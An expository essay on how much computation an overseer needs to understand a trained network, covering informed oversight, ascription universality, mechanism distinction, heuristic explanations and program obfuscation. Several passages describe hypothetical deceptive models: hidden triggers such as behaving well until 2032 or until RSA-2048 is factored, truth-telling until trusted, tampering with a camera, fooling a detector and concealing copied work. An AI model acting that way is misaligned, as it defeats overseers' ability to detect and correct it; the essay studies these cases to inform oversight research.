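# The computational cost of understanding what a learned system does

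## The overseer's problem and what a budget means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the function's shape, the training examples, and a measure of error. In each training step, a computer runs the network on some of the examples, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. After enough steps, the network can label images or write working code, although nobody wrote down how to do either.

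Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing description by reverse-engineering the network, which means working out from its weights which algorithm they carry out. The overseer, who must judge what a model does and why, needs the result most. The overseer may be a single engineer, a team, or a team with AI tools. How much computation the work takes is an open question. It might grow in proportion to the computation the model itself requires, so that anyone with enough to train a system also has enough to understand it. It might also grow faster than any fixed power of the model's size, in which case understanding would fall further behind with each larger model.

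Training doesn't make the overseer's problem easier. The essay *Towards formalizing universality* simplifies training to three steps: collect labelled images, search over simple programs for one that predicts the labels well, and run that program on a new image. The search selects for accurate predictions, so a tidy program and a tangled one that make the same predictions score the same, and the engineers get whichever one the search reaches first.

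Having the weights is also less useful than it sounds. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle and asked which input string makes its output positive. A solver's write-up, the *jane street puzzle blog* (2026), describes a file of 2,721 linear layers with whole-number weights, no training code and no account of the architecture. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows a solver named Alex through the last few layers, which compare a 16-byte value v with a stored reference x. For each byte they compute

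ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers the result is 1 when v = x and 0 in every other case. The final layer adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all sixteen bytes match. This is a complete and correct account of the end of the network, and it left the puzzle unsolved, because Alex still had to discover what the earlier layers do to the input to produce v. The puzzle was also a kind case. In a conventionally trained network, as the *jane street puzzle blog* points out, the activations spread diffusely over millions of parameters.

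### The informed oversight problem

An overseer who can inspect an agent's action may still need to know how the agent produced it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. Suppose an overseer trains an agent by scoring its actions, and the overseer is smarter than the agent and has more computation available. The scores can still be wrong, because the agent's computation may contain evidence about the action that the overseer doesn't have.

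In Christiano's example, an agent is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with some modifications. The agent needed only one source to make the copy, but the overseer would have to compare the drawing with every picture the agent could have used to establish that it is not a copy. An overseer who cannot do this must give the copy the same score as an original one, so training on those scores does not encourage originality.

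If the agent uses an attention mechanism, a component that selects which stored items to read, the overseer can simply check which pictures it read. If training has worked the picture into the weights, no such record exists, and someone has to reverse-engineer the weights to find it.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem more formally. A strong overseer B has a utility function U. A weaker agent A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y). The incentives come out right if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot foresee which way B's estimate will err. B can be the stronger party and still fail this test. Take a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, and let U reward any partial grid that belongs to some full solution. The agent solves the puzzle and hands in a part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too,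 but most of the solutions it finds will disagree with the agent's fragment, so they say nothing about whether the fragment is good.

The overseer could respond in several ways, each with a drawback. It could reject any action it does not understand. That is safe, but it rules out every action that works for reasons that are hard to discover, so the developer gets a weaker system. The overseer could instead train the agent to explain itself, but the agent would then have conflicting aims, because an explanation helpful enough to expose a flaw also lowers the agent's score. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* offers a partial solution that uses incentives and relies on advice, meaning extra information that makes concealment detectable. It assumes that the overseer can describe a set that always contains at least one useful piece of advice, and that the agent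 correctly models the altered reward scheme. The first assumption is strong, because such advice may be easy to use but very hard to find. jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes, and notes that B would then have to understand something about A's mental architecture. The overseer therefore still has to interpret the weights, and needs to know how much computation that will take.

### Three meanings of a budget

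Let T be the number of arithmetic operations the model uses. The overseer's overhead is the number of operations used for oversight, divided by T. Writers who say that oversight is or is not within budget may mean any of three budgets.

The strictest budget that still grows with the model is a constant multiple of T. The overseer may use kT, where k is a number, perhaps 2 or 10, fixed before anyone knows which model it will oversee. *Towards formalizing universality* aims at this standard when it defines ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has this property if it is better informed than any computation it has to judge. The essay says the overseer should be "only slightly more powerful" than the computation, and compares this with a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine with a modest slowdown.

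A polynomial budget allows T², T³ or some other fixed power of T. Complexity theorists like this budget because whether a procedure runs in polynomial time doesn't depend on the computer or programming style, and because a polynomial-time procedure can call another as a subroutine and remain polynomial. But the budget is far too loose to be a practical limit. If a model took T = 10²⁶ operations to train, a budget of T² would allow 10⁵² operations.

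A budget set as a fixed number of hours does not depend on T. An auditor may have six weeks whatever the size of the system. If the system is large enough, the auditor cannot even read all its weights in that time. At one weight per second, a person would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion. Software can read far more, but a fixed amount of computation will also eventually be too little if models keep growing.

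It also matters whether T measures the compute used to train the model or to run it once. If the overseer does a job once per model, such as recovering the model's algorithm, it can compare the compute for that job with the compute used in training. If it checks every action, it has to compare each check with a single run, which for a large model takes many trillions of times less compute than training.

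The constant multiple is the practical standard because developers compete. If a safe system needs far more compute than an unsafe one that does the same work, developers are under pressure to build the unsafe one. They can absorb a constant factor, or reduce it by inspecting only some actions. An overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the agent doubles the total if it inspects one action in ten, and adds a tenth if it inspects one in a hundred. If the overhead grows with the model, sampling works only for a while, since inspections would have to become rarer with every generation. This argument depends on competition. A rule that bound all developers equally could make an overhead of 50 tolerable, but not one in the billions.

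### Hard problems, and functions that run one way

Most theoretical results on reverse-engineering use terms from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the length of the input.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some procedure answers in polynomial time. One example is whether a list of n names is in alphabetical order, which takes at most n − 1 comparisons to check.

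NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time procedure can check. One example is whether a partly filled Sudoku grid, of any size, has a solution. A completed grid proves that it does, and checking the rows, columns and boxes is quick, though finding the completed grid may be slow.

In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short certificate. An example is the question of whether an electronic circuit outputs 0 on every input. One input that yields a 1 proves that the answer is "no", but no known kind of certificate for "yes" is always short. Many of an overseer's questions have this form, because "the model never does such a thing" is a claim about all inputs.

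Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy put one such question inside another. An example is whether any circuit of at most fifty gates agrees with a given large circuit on every input. If a colleague produces a fifty-gate candidate, the overseer still has to check that it agrees with the large circuit on every input, which is itself a coNP question.

Theorists compare problems by reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another. Sudoku, for example, translates into a colouring problem. Each cell becomes a point, two points are joined if their cells must differ, and a few extra points fix the given digits. Solving the puzzle then means colouring the points with nine colours so that no two joined points share a colour. Any fast method for colouring therefore gives a fast method for Sudoku, so colouring is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP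 translates into it in this way. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if we assume they do. It also concerns the worst case, the hardest instance of each size, and the networks that training actually produces may be easier.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert in the average case, meaning on a typical output. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. The existence of one-way functions is also an unproved assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, though everyday cryptography depends on it.

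jessicat uses a one-way function O, with the standard hash function SHA-256 as the example, to reduce informed oversight to its bones. Let U reward any string y that equals O(111x) for some x. The agent picks x, puts three 1s in front, computes O once and hands in the result. The overseer sees y and has to say whether a suitable x exists. If x has 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, and no known method does much better than trying them. An overseer with a million times the agent's computation has made up for about 20 of the 100 bits.

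In this version the agent could help by handing over x, which is a certificate in the NP sense. jessicat's second version removes this option by having U reward strings that are *not* of the form O(111x) for any short x. The honest agent generates y at random and has nothing to hand over, because its claim is that no such x exists. The overseer could require the agent to draw its string by a provably random procedure, but jessicat doubts that this generalises to problems significantly different from this one. The artwork example has the same asymmetry. A copyist could prove the copying by pointing to the source, but has good reason not to. There is no single picture an honest artist could point to as proof of originality.

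### What a polynomial costs

A polynomial-time computation can still be too large to carry out, which is easiest to see in numbers. Let n be the number of weights. The last row gives a rough estimate of the operations needed to train a network of that size, 120n². This combines two common rules of thumb, that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text, and that it uses about twenty tokens per weight.

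| Cost in operations | n = 100 | n = 10⁶ | n = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| n² | 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| n³ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10³⁶ |
| 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | a number of 301,030 digits | a number of about 301 billion digits |
| Training, 120n² | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Developers often train on more text than the rule suggests, and some designs use only part of their weights on each token, so the last row is accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two. It is still in the right range, since California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations.

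An exponential analysis is infeasible even for a network of 100 weights, where it would take ten thousand times as many operations as that legal threshold. A cubic analysis takes slightly less compute than training at 100 weights. At a million weights it takes about 8,000 times as much compute as training, though 10¹⁸ operations are still well within reach of a modest computing cluster. At a trillion weights it takes about eight billion times as much compute as training, which is ten billion times the legal threshold. A quadratic analysis takes less than one per cent of the training compute at every size in the table.

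Cubic procedures are common. The textbook method for computing the determinant of an n × n matrix, for example, takes on the order of n³ steps. *Determinant Estimation Under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2025 machine-learning paper, says that this many steps "can already be prohibitive" for large matrices, and that in modern applications even storing the matrices can be the bottleneck. An overseer who wanted a matrix with one row and one column for each of a trillion weights would have to store 10²⁴ entries before starting the computation.

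A theorem that some form of reverse-engineering takes polynomial time is therefore not enough for the overseer, who also needs to know the exponent and sometimes the constant factor. A hardness theorem applies more directly to the overseer's budget. If no polynomial-time method exists, and the model's own running time is polynomial in its size, then no method can stay within a constant multiple of that running time on every instance.

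### Two jobs

"Working out the algorithm" covers two tasks that may take very different amounts of computation. The first is to get from a network's weights to a statement of the steps they carry out. Alex was doing this with the Jane Street network, and Christiano has a formal version of the task in a random-oracle model, where programs may query a shared source of random answers. The second is to acquire the theory that explains why those steps give good results.

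*Towards formalizing universality* gives an example in which the first job is finished and the second has not begun. A search has found a procedure that predicts, say, whether the stock market will rise today. The procedure fills in a square table of numbers, A. Certain entries must be equal, certain entries may not exceed others, and the table must be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that a particular family of sums is never negative. Of all the tables that meet these constraints, the procedure picks the one with the largest log-determinant and outputs its top left entry.

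An overseer could recover every word of that description from the weights and still not know why anyone should believe the forecast. They would also need an interpretation, in which each row stands for an uncertain proposition about the world and the entry in row i and column j stands for the probability that propositions i and j are both true. This interpretation explains the constraints. For instance, if propositions i and j together imply k, the probability of i and j cannot exceed the probability of i and k. It also gives a reason to want a large log-determinant. For a bell-shaped distribution, the log-determinant measures, up to constants, how uncertain the distribution is, so the rule resembles a preference for the table that leaves the most uncertainty while fitting the known facts. The procedure does not contain this interpretation and runs just as well without it.

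The essay gives three reasons to expect trouble with the second job. Finding the argument that a procedure works is an additional problem to finding the procedure, and it might be much harder. A version of the argument that people can follow may be much larger than the procedure it justifies. And some good procedures may have no clean argument behind them, in which case their record of success is the only evidence for them. The essay also offers the hope, without claiming to prove it, that searching for the right interpretation of the rows need not be much harder than the search that found the procedure. Whether the overseer's budget is large enough depends a good deal on whether that is true. The search done in training ends when the predictions are good, and a budget of k times the training compute covers the search for the theory only if the theory is about as easy to find as the procedure.

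## Deciding how much of a model must be understood

How much computation an overseer needs depends on what they want to find out. For example, a network might read a plan of action and predict what a security camera will show after someone carries it out. The overseer might ask how often the network predicts a smiling face over some range of plans. They might ask whether it predicts the face for a single plan because a person will be standing there or because someone will have taped a photograph over the lens. They might want everything the network has worked out about the scene, including the parts outside the camera's view. Or they might want its algorithm in a form an engineer can read, or a proof that no plan leads to a particular prediction.

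| Target | What the overseer gets | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour | How often an output occurs on a stated distribution of inputs | Its cause, and behaviour on other inputs |
| Cause of an output | Which of two mechanisms produced it | Everything else the model has worked out |
| Everything the computation implies | The facts about the world that the model's internal state carries | An algorithm anyone can read |
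| Readable algorithm | The steps, in terms a person can follow | Why the steps work, and what follows from them |
| Proof for all inputs | A guarantee without exceptions | The reason it holds |

The targets are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, but reaching a later one doesn't always mean reaching the earlier ones. For instance, a proof can give no insight. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes a small circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. Checking every combination proves this but doesn't show why. The reason is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does.

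An engineer can also read an algorithm without knowing what its consequences are. A program that simulates every atom in a room might fit on a few pages, but nobody could tell from those pages whether the people in the room are quarrelling. Reading an algorithm doesn't always reveal why its steps work either, as with Christiano's log-determinant procedure.

### One output, two causes

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the cause of a prediction matters. If a planner searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good, it may find some that work by tampering with the camera. The predicted picture looks the same whether the outcome is good or the camera has been tampered with, so the overseer has to find the difference inside the network.

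ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) uses a test for prime numbers to show how hard it could be to tell mechanisms apart. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass, and most composites fail after a few tries. But rare composites called Carmichael numbers pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

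A number n with no repeated prime factor passes the test for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime n meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. A pass, like the smiling face, can therefore have two different causes. Someone who uses the test to search for a prime with a property that is rare among primes but common among composites may well find a Carmichael number instead.

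Mathematicians can tell the two apart because they have better tests, but they found these only in the 1970s, after using the Fermat test for a long time. Christiano, who wrote the post, knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering. The claim would cover every possible circuit, so a failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it.

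If no efficient test can distinguish two possible causes of an output, being able to read the algorithm won't provide one. Someone could understand every line of the Fermat primality test and still not know whether a number that passed was prime or composite.

### Ascription universality

Christiano set out ascription universality in *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019) as an attempt to define what it takes to know everything a computation implies, and he called the definition preliminary. The definition involves an overseer A, which answers questions in some language L, and a computation C that A has to judge.

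A is designed so that we can find out what it believes by asking it in L and taking the answer at face value. This won't work for C, which may not answer questions, or may answer them falsely. Christiano lists other ways of ascribing beliefs to C. If C plays chess, for example, we can assume it is trying to win and infer from its moves what it must believe about the position. We can also ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C(113327) = 1, and C(113327) would have been 0 had 113327 been composite, then C in this sense knows that 113327 is prime. He says he doesn't know how to make "would have been" precise for a mathematical fact.

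Christiano requires A to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C, rather than choosing one of these procedures. A procedure is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that prints "yes" to every question is right about Fermat's last theorem, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied the knowledge themselves. Someone could also ascribe religious views to an adding machine, but A can easily compete with those because the machine has done no work that would make them accurate. Christiano says the boundary of "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition.

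The next question is when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too strict to require A to be more accurate about everything. Even a person who learns something true will get some questions more wrong, as when dark clouds raise their estimate of rain on a day that stays dry. Christiano instead takes the standpoint of a particular judge and asks whose estimates the judge would adopt. From the standpoint of a judge with beliefs E, the beliefs E¹ dominate the beliefs E² if

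E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following.

- X is any quantity that stays between fixed limits, such as one that equals 1 if a plan works and 0 if it fails.
- E¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X, and E²[X] is the estimate ascribed to C. E¹ and E² themselves stand for infinite tables of such estimates.
- E[…] is the judge's own estimate. The judge might be the engineer who built the system. They don't know what the two tables contain, so they have expectations about the entries too.
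- The bar means "given that", and Φ(E¹, E²) is a piece of information about the two tables. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology", so that whenever it holds, a finite number of entries, each known to finite precision, is enough to confirm it.

Suppose the judge learns that the overseer puts the plan's chance of working between 0.89 and 0.91, while C puts it between 0.19 and 0.21. The right-hand side of the equation is the judge's expectation of the overseer's estimate, so it lies between 0.89 and 0.91. The left-hand side, the judge's own estimate, must therefore lie in the same range, regardless of C's much lower estimate. Since the equation has to hold for every Φ, nothing the judge could learn about the two tables would make them side with C. In the judge's view, the overseer has already taken account of anything useful in C's beliefs.

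Informed oversight requires this. Suppose the overseer rewards an action a with E¹[U(a)], its estimate of the action's true value, and the agent prefers a₁ to a₂ because a₁ gets a higher reward. Let X = U(a₁) − U(a₂), and let Φ be the information that E¹[X] is positive. The right-hand side is then positive, so the left-hand side is too, and the judge also expects a₁ to be better. In the copied-drawing example, the overseer would know about the copying whenever the agent's computation contained that information.

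Relying on a judge's standpoint complicates the definition. A has to know everything the judge knows, because if the judge thinks of a random digit that A cannot learn, the equation fails for that digit. A debate that Paul arbitrates may therefore be universal from Paul's standpoint but not from Alice's. Dominance also depends on how A reaches its estimates, since a judge may trust a long calculation but distrust a guess that happens to give the same numbers. C can still get lucky by acting on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be right. Christiano hopes a better definition will remove the dependence on a judge, probably through an account of justified belief, which philosophers have long struggled to give.

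No fixed A could dominate every C, because someone could always write a more sophisticated C. Christiano therefore works with a family A[C], whose resources grow with C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity. For example, A[C] might be a debate between perfect debaters that runs longer when C is more complex. In the practical version, A[C] also gets C as a hint. For instance, the debaters might share weights and activations with the network throughout its training. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Christiano doubts that any of his practical proposals would meet this standard without some further mechanism.

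The hoped-for overhead is measured in calls, a unit from another thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, up to a limit of n calls in total. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* defines HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH") as the limiting case in which n is unbounded. In a comment on his essay, Christiano says he is aiming for HCH with a budget of kn calls to dominate HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3, judging a computation equivalent to a million calls would take three million. Christiano offers this constant-multiple budget as an aim, without a proof that any such k exists.

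He states the aim in two forms, and both leave out some of the computation. One assumes perfect optimisation. The other gives the larger HCH some advice, and the kn calls include using the advice but not finding it. In one of the essay's constructions, the advice is the best string of about the same length as C's description. Trying every 1,000-bit string would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, so a small k in the idealised setting is little guide to how much computation a real overseer would need.

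### Deduction and physical modelling

Christiano tests the definition on a simplified version of training, a search for a program f that answers past questions correctly. In his deduction case, f combines the facts it is given with a few axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", and draws a short chain of conclusions.

An overseer who can see the training data can follow the same chain and work out how probable the axioms make the recorded hands. If the axioms fit well, the overseer can use Bayes' rule to gain confidence in them. Suppose the overseer starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the rule about Bob's eyes is true, and the rule doubles the probability of each of twenty recorded hands. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by about a million, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour. The overseer can then apply the axioms to a new hand and reach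 every belief that f reaches. This seems to require only modest computation, because the overseer mostly repeats steps that f took. But the example assumes that f's axioms use concepts the overseer already has.

The modelling case drops that assumption. f sets up a physical situation, uses a model of the dynamics to predict what happens next, and reads the answer off the final state. The overseer can again confirm from past data that the dynamics are accurate. But if f simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, a reasonable procedure might ascribe to C extensive beliefs about them. The overseer then has to match those beliefs starting from a list of atomic positions.

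Christiano proposes searching for "bridging" hypotheses, which link low-level states to high-level facts. One such hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice's hand. If this is true, it should explain other things the overseer knows, such as why the cup moves when the cluster closes around it. Each fact the hypothesis explains is evidence for it, and with enough evidence the overseer can use it to read facts about Alice off the simulation. The log-determinant procedure also needs hypotheses of this kind.

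The computation required depends on how long the search for a bridge takes. Christiano hopes that in both cases this search isn't much harder than the original one. In the modelling case, he reasons that the physics had to account for high-level facts to be selected, so it must already encode part of the correspondence. This argument is plausible for the facts in the training questions, but weaker for facts that no training question covered, which are the ones an overseer would most want to recover.

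Christiano worries mainly about opaque methods that simply work, and less about computations that design their own successors. If f designs a new method g for stated reasons, an overseer who has matched f's beliefs also has f's reasons for trusting g, and can use them to start understanding g.

### Wei Dai's objection

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, by Alex Zhu, gives a hard example of such a method. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many through flashes of insight that he could not explain. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them by ordinary means, but Zhu knew of nobody who had learned to reason as Ramanujan did. Zhu doubted that people who break questions into explicit verbal steps could reproduce the intuitions of an AI theorem-prover that worked like Ramanujan, even if they could check its theorems.

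Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, find out why it works, and then reason in the same way. He saw no reason to expect this to be quick. The overseer might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory, for example about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The budget could be super-linear or even super-polynomial, in which case no constant k would be enough.

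Christiano wanted universality for iterated amplification, a scheme in which a person, assisted by copies of the current model, oversees the training of the next one. Wei Dai also argued that if the overseer understands everything the model does at each small step of training, the scheme would lose to machine learning without such constraints. The overseer would in effect be programming the model by hand through a long series of small adjustments. Programmers who can write any code they like should do better than programmers limited to such adjustments, and machine learning presumably does better still, or it would not be the standard to compete with.

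Christiano replied that the overseer doesn't need a designer's understanding. A universal reasoner may rely on a method because it works. It needs to understand more only when the method also provides information that nobody can check against the data that justified trusting it. For example, if proofs confirm the theorems that Ramanujan's intuition produces, the overseer can trust that intuition for the next theorem. The overseer needs to understand more if the same intuition also suggests things that no proof can confirm.

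Even then, the overseer can reason from the record by comparing the hypothesis "this process outputs true statements" with "this process outputs true statements in the cases I can check", and favouring the simpler one. Wei Dai objected that the second hypothesis might still have a probability of almost 50%, which is far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that the second hypothesis is catastrophic only if the process is trying to make the system fail, for instance by telling the truth until it is trusted enough to deceive the overseer.

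Both hypotheses fit the record equally well, so a longer record can't change the odds between them. The overseer's confidence has to come from their prior or from looking inside the process, and the prior alone offers little reassurance if the process could plausibly be deceptive. Christiano accepted that this is the hard case, and that the overseer would then need to know what is happening inside the process.

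When asked whether the overseer need only rule out malign behaviour, he said that the overseer must understand what facts the model "knows", which is still less than understanding everything it does. His example was linear regression, which probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, although running it is far easier than choosing the coefficients by hand. This answers the claim that every overseer is really a programmer, but it doesn't show that k stays constant for a Ramanujan-like prover, whose intuitions may go well beyond the theorems anyone has checked. A commenter on Zhu's post suggested that one application of HCH could label any computation it can't understand within kN steps as problematic. That would limit the computation needed, but would also reject useful methods that are merely hard to understand.

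### Explanations that nobody can read

An overseer who needs to know what a model knows doesn't have to read the explanation personally. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano argues that finding any explanation is probably much easier than finding one a human can understand. It can't be harder if both are held to the same standard of validity, because every explanation a human can understand is also an explanation.

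GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation of why "happy" and "smile" go together in its output might need up to 175 billion parameters of its own. Nobody could read an explanation that large, but a computer might find it by automated search and then use it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes such an explanation as a text in a formal language that an algorithm takes as input to calculate what the network will do, and that may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network.

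Dropping the requirement that people can read an explanation doesn't remove all the difficulty of finding one. Suppose a network contained a single neuron that was active exactly when the network predicted a person in front of the camera. Finding that neuron would be the hard part of explaining the smiling faces, whether the explanation was for a person or an algorithm. In a real network, the same information may be encoded in a complicated function of many activations, and both kinds of overseer would have to find that function. ARC's standard may also be stricter in one respect, since an explanation that satisfies an interpretability researcher might not be a formally valid argument.

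A proof for all inputs also has to bound the worst case of every interaction between the parts of a network, including incidental ones. ARC considers this unworkable for large networks and proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. They expect a tenth of them to be zeros, though nobody has proved it, and they would revise the estimate if someone found a pattern. The overseer needs less computation for such an explanation but has to accept that it may be wrong.

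### Whether the weaker targets are enough

Understanding a model's average behaviour would be enough for safety if the overseer had a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs and the right distribution of inputs. The overseer could then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably low. ARC points out that a model smarter than the detector might learn to fool it, and even a very accurate estimate of how often the detector fires would not reveal this.

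The input distribution is just as much of a problem. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate is close to zero on today's inputs but might be close to one in 2032. An overseer would have to estimate a probability too small to show up in samples, or include plausible inputs from 2032 in the distribution. Hilton expects methods that examine the model's internals to do this better than methods that only observe its outputs.

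Distinguishing outputs by their causes would help with both problems, because an output that fools a detector or comes from a hidden trigger presumably has a different cause from an ordinary good output. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. In a 2026 overview of the group's work, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the group has mostly set it aside for now. Overseers therefore can't rely on it yet, however much compute they have.

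Ascription universality is enough to score an action correctly from the judge's standpoint, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will act later. A model might follow the rule "behave well until someone factors RSA-2048", a published product of two very large primes. During training, the model can't really be said to know that it will misbehave, so an overseer who knows everything it knows could still approve every action. Christiano proposes adding an adversary that is allowed to describe situations without constructing them. It could ask what the model would do if someone had factored the number, without factoring it. The adversary would need to see enough of the model's workings to know which situation to ask about.

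Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a related gap. Training might search for ways to deceive the overseer and then compress what it finds into something like a lookup table in the weights. No reasonable procedure would ascribe a plan to a lookup table, so the overseer has to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished network.

Christiano's current work looks for explanations that apply beyond the training data but need not be readable or amount to proofs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that a mechanistic account of why a model's predictions are good in training would also show when they will go bad, for example because the model gives true answers only when it predicts that it is in training. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the behaviour they explain.

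## Disentangling a convoluted procedure

Wei Dai's guess that an overseer might need super-polynomial time to untangle a convoluted algorithm has strong support in the worst case. Under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, some programs that were deliberately made hard to read are impossible to untangle in polynomial time. There is much less evidence on whether ordinary training ever produces such a program.

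### One call against 2¹²⁸

Christiano's 2016 account of informed oversight gives a simple version of the argument in the random-oracle model. The oracle is a shared source of random answers that always gives the same answer to the same string. The agent receives an input x and makes its output with a single call to the oracle. To learn how the agent made that output, an overseer has to search all strings eight times as long as x.

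If x has 16 bits, z has 128, so there are 2¹²⁸ strings to try, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if each call took only one operation, the search would take as much computation as 3.4 trillion training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, the size at which California's law begins to apply. If x has 32 bits, there are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ strings to try, and the agent still makes one call.

Within the model, this bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The oracle's answers are independent, so a query about one string reveals nothing about the others, and the overseer can only try them one by one. Real programs have to use something like a hash function instead, so the difficulty of the search becomes an assumption, which isn't always safe. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) cites a result by Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi that some cryptographic schemes are secure with a random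 oracle but insecure with any real function in its place.

The bound also assumes that the overseer can't see the agent's call, since a record of the call would contain z. But someone who has a network's weights can record every operation in every run. The call might have happened during training, with only the answer stored. Otherwise, the argument requires what cryptographers call obfuscation, which means writing a program so that its secrets stay hidden even from someone who sees every step.

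### The virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 conference paper, began the theoretical study of the subject. They define an obfuscator O as a compiler that turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. Ideally, O(P) would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything a reader can efficiently compute from its code could also be efficiently computed by someone who can only run P. Formally, for every efficient reader A there must be an efficient simulator S for which

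|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]|

is negligible. Sᴾ means that S can run P on inputs of its choice but can't see the code, and "negligible" means smaller than one over any polynomial in the size of P, once P is large enough. An overseer would gain nothing from having the weights of a network obfuscated in this way. They might as well use it through a website.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. In outline, the proof uses two programs, C and D, which share two long secret strings, α and β. C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has code for C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. Someone who can only query C and D has almost no chance of guessing α, and so can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. The code therefore reveals something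 that queries don't. Scrambling can't prevent this, because D's output depends only on what C outputs.

The full proof combines the two programs into one and uses one-way functions to construct a family of programs that can't be obfuscated at all. Anyone given a program equivalent to a member of the family can rebuild that member's source code in time roughly quadratic in the given program's running time. If factoring is hard, the family can consist of shallow circuits of threshold gates, which resemble simple artificial neurons.

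This gives little reassurance to an overseer, who needs to be able to read every program they might meet. Barak and colleagues prove only that some programs can't be hidden, and they describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their proof doesn't rule out. It concerns pairs of programs that are the same size and give the same output on every input. If one is obfuscated, the definition requires that no polynomial-time procedure can tell which of the two it was with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

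This guarantee implies that reverse-engineering takes super-polynomial time in the worst case. Suppose an overseer had a polynomial-time procedure that could always identify the original program's method from its obfuscated version. Take two programs that multiply numbers, one by the method taught in school and the other using Fourier transforms, and pad the shorter with idle instructions until they are the same size. After obfuscation, the procedure would output the school method for one and Fourier transforms for the other. This would tell the two apart, which the guarantee rules out. So if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no such procedure does, whether the time limit is kT, T² or any other fixed power of T.

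For years, every proposed construction relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction, formally published in 2021, that relies on four assumptions with longer histories:

- **SXDH.** In certain pairs of groups linked by a bilinear map, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element.
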